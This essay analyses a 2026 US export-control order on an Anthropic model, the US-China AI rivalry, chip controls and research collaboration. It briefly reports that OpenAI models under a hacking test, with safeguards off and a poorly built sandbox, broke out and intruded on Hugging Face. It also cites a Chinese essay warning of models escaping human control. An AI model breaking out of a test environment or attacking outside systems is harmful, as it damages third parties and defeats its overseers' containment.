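The 2025 AI Diffusion rule put model weights on the control list 17 months before the 2026 order. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations is therefore not quite right to describe the order as the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself as a controlled item. Rozenshtein, a law professor, more accurately calls it the first time the government had *enforced* export controls on access to a model, though he is wrong that Trump rescinded the 2025 rule immediately on taking office. The 2025 rule would have controlled copies of the weights but not API access, while the 2026 order, as Anthropic described it, cut off every kind of access.

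### Whether the order was lawful

Commerce did not publish its legal basis. It most likely used its power to tell a company that it needs a licence, which lets Commerce act immediately and without public consultation. Rozenshtein finds this plausible, but thinks the answer depends on exactly what the government was controlling.

Weights are the easiest case because they are plainly technology. But Anthropic's weights stay on its servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would restrict only employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Those employees might include the people best able to repair the flaw.

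The government can also reasonably argue that some of a model's outputs are exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and tools for cyberattacks are among those items. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user working attack code, that answer may qualify.

A ban on all foreign use is much harder to defend. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, which is why the House thought it needed the Remote Access Security Act. To justify so broad a ban as a precaution, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's filters could not block dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute.

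### What the order achieved

The order was oddly targeted even as a security measure. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called it "baffling" because the same administration was loosening controls on chips for China. Chris McGuire similarly complained on ChinaTalk that Canadians could not use the models, while the chips for building such models could still reach China. Some allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and they lost access along with everybody else.

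Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the order drove customers towards foreign models. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. A large model can't be trained in a day, so the order can have influenced only the timing and marketing of the release. But it could plausibly have damaged trust, since foreign hospitals and banks now know they can lose access to an American model on a Friday evening. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that the ban locked out most of the laboratories' own engineers, on the grounds that up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are now American citizens.

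The order is best judged by how long it could have kept the capability out of foreign hands. Britain's AI Security Institute, in a report described by Lawfare, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. According to R Street, several AI agents working together had already reproduced what the restricted model could do. This evidence supports Hao's objection that others can recreate a model, although "easily", the word in Sumability's digest of the essay, goes too far. A control on a closed model can delay others by some months, and whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the capability is.

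### Biological weapons and hacking

A delay of a few months is hard to value for biological weapons because an attacker faces so many other obstacles. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and still failed to make a working biological weapon. Growing, processing and spreading a pathogen takes practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey. This objection was strong in 2023 but has weakened since. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models often exceeded human experts in biological expertise. Such a model can go beyond written instructions by helping a novice work out why an experiment failed, but it still cannot do the lab work for them.

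The objection hardly applies to hacking, because attack code is both the instructions and the weapon, and a model that writes it can often run it too. By mid-2026, an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability had led to a real security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, and the incident happened because of what Lawfare calls a "sloppy testing sandbox".

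Hao's complaint that nobody could say which models were dangerous was therefore much weaker in June 2026, when officials could name a model and a particular way of misusing it, and the two sides could argue about evidence. Officials still lacked a rule for the next case. Tech Policy Press distinguishes between controlling a model because it can do something new and controlling it because it can do something sensitive, whether or not other models can do the same. Anthropic's defence relied on the first standard, under which a control should end once a comparable model is public, perhaps within months. The second standard would cover almost every frontier model. The government did not publicly adopt either. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, though Graylin and Rosenwasser say that it soon extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

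A proven hacking ability makes even a short delay more valuable, because defenders who have the model can use the time to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. The June order cut off allied governments and, in practice, American companies too, so for 18 days it held up much of the repair work that could have justified a delay. Just Security's article on open models had suggested the narrower approach of giving only vetted people access to the riskiest ones. Vetting would also apply to attackers inside the United States, whom an export control does not reach.

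## Chinese researchers and the case against a race

American and Chinese scientists collaborate on a good deal of research. Hao had reported on this for the Wall Street Journal in the months before her essay, and it underlies her objection to treating AI as a race that one of the two countries must win. If each country's research depends on the other's, a government that cuts the ties also slows its own research.

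In *The case for the U.S.-China Science and Technology Agreement*, Kaiser Kuo (2023) interviewed Hao about this reporting a month before the essay came out. The agreement dates from 1979. Under pressure from some members of Congress, the Biden administration had just extended it for only six months. Hao's article used figures from the data company Clarivate on papers in high-quality journals. Of those with an American author, 33 per cent in telecommunications also had a Chinese author, as did 28 per cent in nanoscience and 27 per cent in fuel and energy.

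For AI, Hao drew on conferences she had attended, where she estimated that about 40 per cent of participants were from China. Researchers from Google and Baidu might compare methods for building recommendation systems, but each company would still have to train a system on its own data before using it. Visa problems were making it harder to attend meetings in the United States and Canada, and organisers had held one of the 2023 conferences in Rwanda. Some of the contact was about safety. Sam Altman and an Anthropic executive had joined a Beijing conference by video, and Hao asked why governments would cut ties that researchers thought essential for reducing risk.

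Hao interviewed Tian Xia, a professor of medicine at UCLA who studies how microscopic particles affect the body. Chinese laboratories had the expensive equipment and the many graduate students this work needs, but he had stopped collaborating with them because he was afraid of becoming a target. Hao said the same of many others she spoke to. Kuo connected their fear to the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. Hao had helped investigate it for MIT Technology Review, which found that nearly 90 per cent of the people charged were of Chinese heritage.

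The two governments did renew the agreement, in December 2024, but limited it to basic research and left out AI.

### ResNet

The best example of how closely AI research in the two countries is connected is probably ResNet, a design for neural networks that four Chinese researchers at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory published in 2015. A neural network passes data through a series of layers, and at the time, adding more layers beyond a certain point made networks worse. The researchers added a shortcut around each small group of layers. If *x* is what goes into the group and *F(x)* is what its layers compute, the output is

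*x* + *F(x)*

The layers then only have to learn what to change. If no change is useful, *F(x)* can stay near zero and the data passes through intact, so extra layers do little harm. Lead author Kaiming He notes that virtually all generative AI models, including ChatGPT, now use these connections. Bela reports in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo* that a Nature analysis found the paper to be the most cited of the century.

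MacroPolo (2019) followed the four authors' careers. Kaiming He joined Facebook's AI laboratory in California. Two others went to Megvii, a Chinese company that the United States later put on its Entity List, accusing it of helping to repress a minority through surveillance in Xinjiang. The fourth helped found a self-driving car company in Beijing. American companies gained enormously from the research the four did in Beijing, but Hao's opponents can also use this example, because two of them went on to work for Megvii.

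### Training with weaker chips

In May 2023 the Journal published an article by Hao on how Chinese companies were coping with the chip controls. According to a summary by Tom's Hardware, they were using Nvidia's reduced A800 and H800 chips in larger numbers, training one model on several types of chip at once, and combining software techniques that reduce the computing a model needs. American companies seldom mixed chips because it is difficult and unreliable. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei had tried it, according to research papers that the Journal reviewed.

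The article also reported doubts. Chinese companies might need three times as many H800s as an American company would need H100s. Chinese-made chips lacked good software and tended to crash. Huawei had trained a language model, PanGu-Σ, entirely on its own Ascend chips. The model led on a few Chinese-language tasks but had shortcomings. Analysts expected the lack of H100s to hurt more over time. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said that if one software method worked well, Chinese companies could "effectively circumvent the sanctions".

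The article has held up well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough that Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 2,048 H800 chips. That spring, Fortune (2025) reported that Huawei had used Ascend chips to train a model that was similar in size to Meta's Llama 3 but still behind the latest American models and DeepSeek's.

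### The "China card"

In 2023 Hao was mostly objecting to a particular policy, but by 2025 she was describing the Chinese threat as a pretext. That June, in the Diplomat interview *Why AI Companies Are ‘Modern-Day Empires’*, Mercy Kuo asked her about OpenAI's part in US-China relations. Hao answered that whenever anyone scrutinized AI companies, "Sam Altman will wave the China card". In 2026 she told Giussani in the Green European Journal that "China is a card that Silicon Valley has played for a decade".

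She also began to argue that the policy had failed by its own standards. "The gap has continued to close between the U.S. and China," she said in the TechCrunch article *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists* (Bellan, 2025). She told Giussani that Silicon Valley had promised American dominance if Washington restricted China and left the industry unregulated, but that TikTok and Chinese open-weight models had spread around the world instead.

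TikTok is a poor example because it passed a billion users in 2021, before the chip controls. The point about open-weight models is much stronger. Lawfare lists Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think among the models built on Alibaba's Qwen. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate, according to a podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). But people often choose an open-weight model because it is cheap and nobody can withdraw it, so its popularity does not prove that it is as good as the best closed models.

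Hao also told The Diplomat that the China Initiative had led many Chinese researchers to move home, and that the pandemic had kept others from leaving. The Guardian profiled one who returned, Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a leading AI research centre at UCLA with Pentagon grants and went back to Beijing in August 2020 after 28 years in the United States. But Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did.

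The effect on students was clearer. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that, compared with other students, ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes as tensions rose. Many chose other English-speaking countries, so the talent America lost did not always go to China. Hao is right that the hostility deprived the United States of talent, but it seems to have deterred newcomers far more than it drove out established researchers.

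### The case for chip controls

Developers need chips to test ideas, train models and run them for customers, so a shortage slows all three. China cannot easily make up the shortage on its own. AI Frontiers notes that Japan and the Netherlands, the other two countries that make advanced chipmaking machines, adopted controls similar to the American ones soon after October 2022. In 2025 Fortune put Huawei's Ascend chips about 20 per cent behind Nvidia's H100 and at least 66 per cent behind its newer Blackwell chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China is falling further behind in chips even as its models improve, and David Feith made a similar argument in June 2026 testimony.

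Chinese companies also have much less money to spend on AI than American ones. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Brookings attributes the shortage of computing power in Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls.

Anthropic goes further and argues that a lead in computing would make the world safer. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation. Democracies then set the rules for AI, and Anthropic thinks safety talks with China would be most likely to succeed in this scenario. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up.

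The argument is plausible for companies. A laboratory with a rival a few weeks behind will be reluctant to test a model for three months, while one with a comfortable lead has time to do so. The argument is less convincing for governments, because a country that is behind may see a safety agreement as a way to keep it behind. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up. And if American companies use their lead to go faster, as they mostly have so far, the lead won't improve safety.

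### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates for 2026 put the gap at several months. Brookings says "several months or more". According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, DeepSeek estimated in April that its V4 model was three to six months behind the frontier. The British AI Security Institute's estimate for open-weight models is close to that.

Two releases that summer made the gap look smaller. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could match models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning tasks that take many steps. But Anthropic had already released the stronger Fable 5. In July Moonshot launched Kimi K3, one of two new Chinese models that their makers said could compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Share prices fell, and The Verge's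 *America needs to stop getting shocked by Chinese AI* (2026) complained that the reaction was predictable.

Hao is right that Chinese developers are close behind. But models now improve faster than they did in 2023, so a six-month gap is a larger difference in capability than it was then.

### What would have happened without controls

A narrowing gap does not show that the chip controls failed. Judging them would require comparing today's gap with the gap that would exist without them, which nobody can observe.

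Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese models were 18 months behind in 2022 and are six months behind now. If the gap would have shrunk to two months without controls, the controls gained the United States four months, even though China caught up by a year. If the gap would have been six months anyway, the controls made no difference to it. If Chinese companies would have kept buying from Nvidia, worked less hard on efficiency and ended up nine months behind, the controls backfired.

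Hao's account of workarounds fits the last possibility best, and scarcity clearly did push Chinese engineers towards efficient methods. But those methods are also useful to people with more chips. DeepSeek published many of its techniques, so American laboratories could apply them to far larger clusters. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, which suggests that the company had not benefited from the ban.

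Chinese companies also got a lot of American computing power despite the controls. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that they bought large numbers of advanced AI chips legally, used others through the cloud and smuggled in more. Some sent their data abroad instead. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips. An investor in a fund that leases out such servers recalled being told to move fast "before the rules tighten up".

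Supporters of controls conclude from this that the government never properly tried them. Hao would say that a policy with this many ways around it was never going to work. Both have a point, but the leaks made the controls weak, so we can't learn much from the record since 2022 about what strict ones would do.

The committee also found that Chinese companies extract capabilities from American models. Chip controls do nothing to stop this. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether copying explains most of China's progress, because researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers and because laboratories everywhere distil each other's models. Publication counts are a rough measure, but ResNet is a good reason to doubt that Chinese AI is mainly imitation.

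My best guess is that the controls slowed Chinese developers somewhat, probably by months. The evidence does not allow anything more precise.

Lohn (2026) noted in testimony in April that, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, China had not bought any H200s since sales reopened. A country desperate for computing would have bought as many as it could. Chinese companies can now buy some H200s, according to Odd Lots' *Grace Shao on What the World Should Know About Chinese AI*. The delay was most likely because Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, argues that Chinese policymakers now have every incentive to build a chip industry that does not depend on anyone else. This is the long-run drawback of export controls that critics predicted in 2022.

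### Whether China is racing

If the Chinese government thought the first country to build superintelligence would win everything, it would be unlikely to let its laboratories go without chips for the sake of domestic industry. China's main AI policy, an August 2025 plan called AI Plus, has the more ordinary aim of getting AI into factories, research, health care and public services, with a target of 70 per cent adoption in key areas by 2027. Hass says that talk of a race obscures the differences between the United States and China, since private investment drives American AI and state planning drives much of China's.

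But China is also competing. Its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 long predates the chip controls, and Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence. DeepSeek says openly that it is trying to build AGI. Chinese companies are racing at least as hard as the country's planners will let them, and those planners have several goals.

Chinese officials have also started to sound more like the people in Washington whom Hao criticized. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, a November 2026 essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that frontier models were showing signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said he had not seen such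 strong language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering an AI system's whole life.

The essay weakens the claim that China would ignore the danger if the United States slowed down. It also gives Beijing a reason to negotiate even if China isn't behind. But a single essay isn't government policy, and a government can warn about a technology while building it as fast as possible, as American companies do.

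On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls, covering 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reports that preventing misuse was one of the stated aims. The draft would require a licence to deploy a restricted model abroad but would not cover foreigners who use one through a website or an API. It would also exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The American rule of January 2025 made similar exceptions, so under either government's rules Qwen and Kimi could keep spreading much as they do now.
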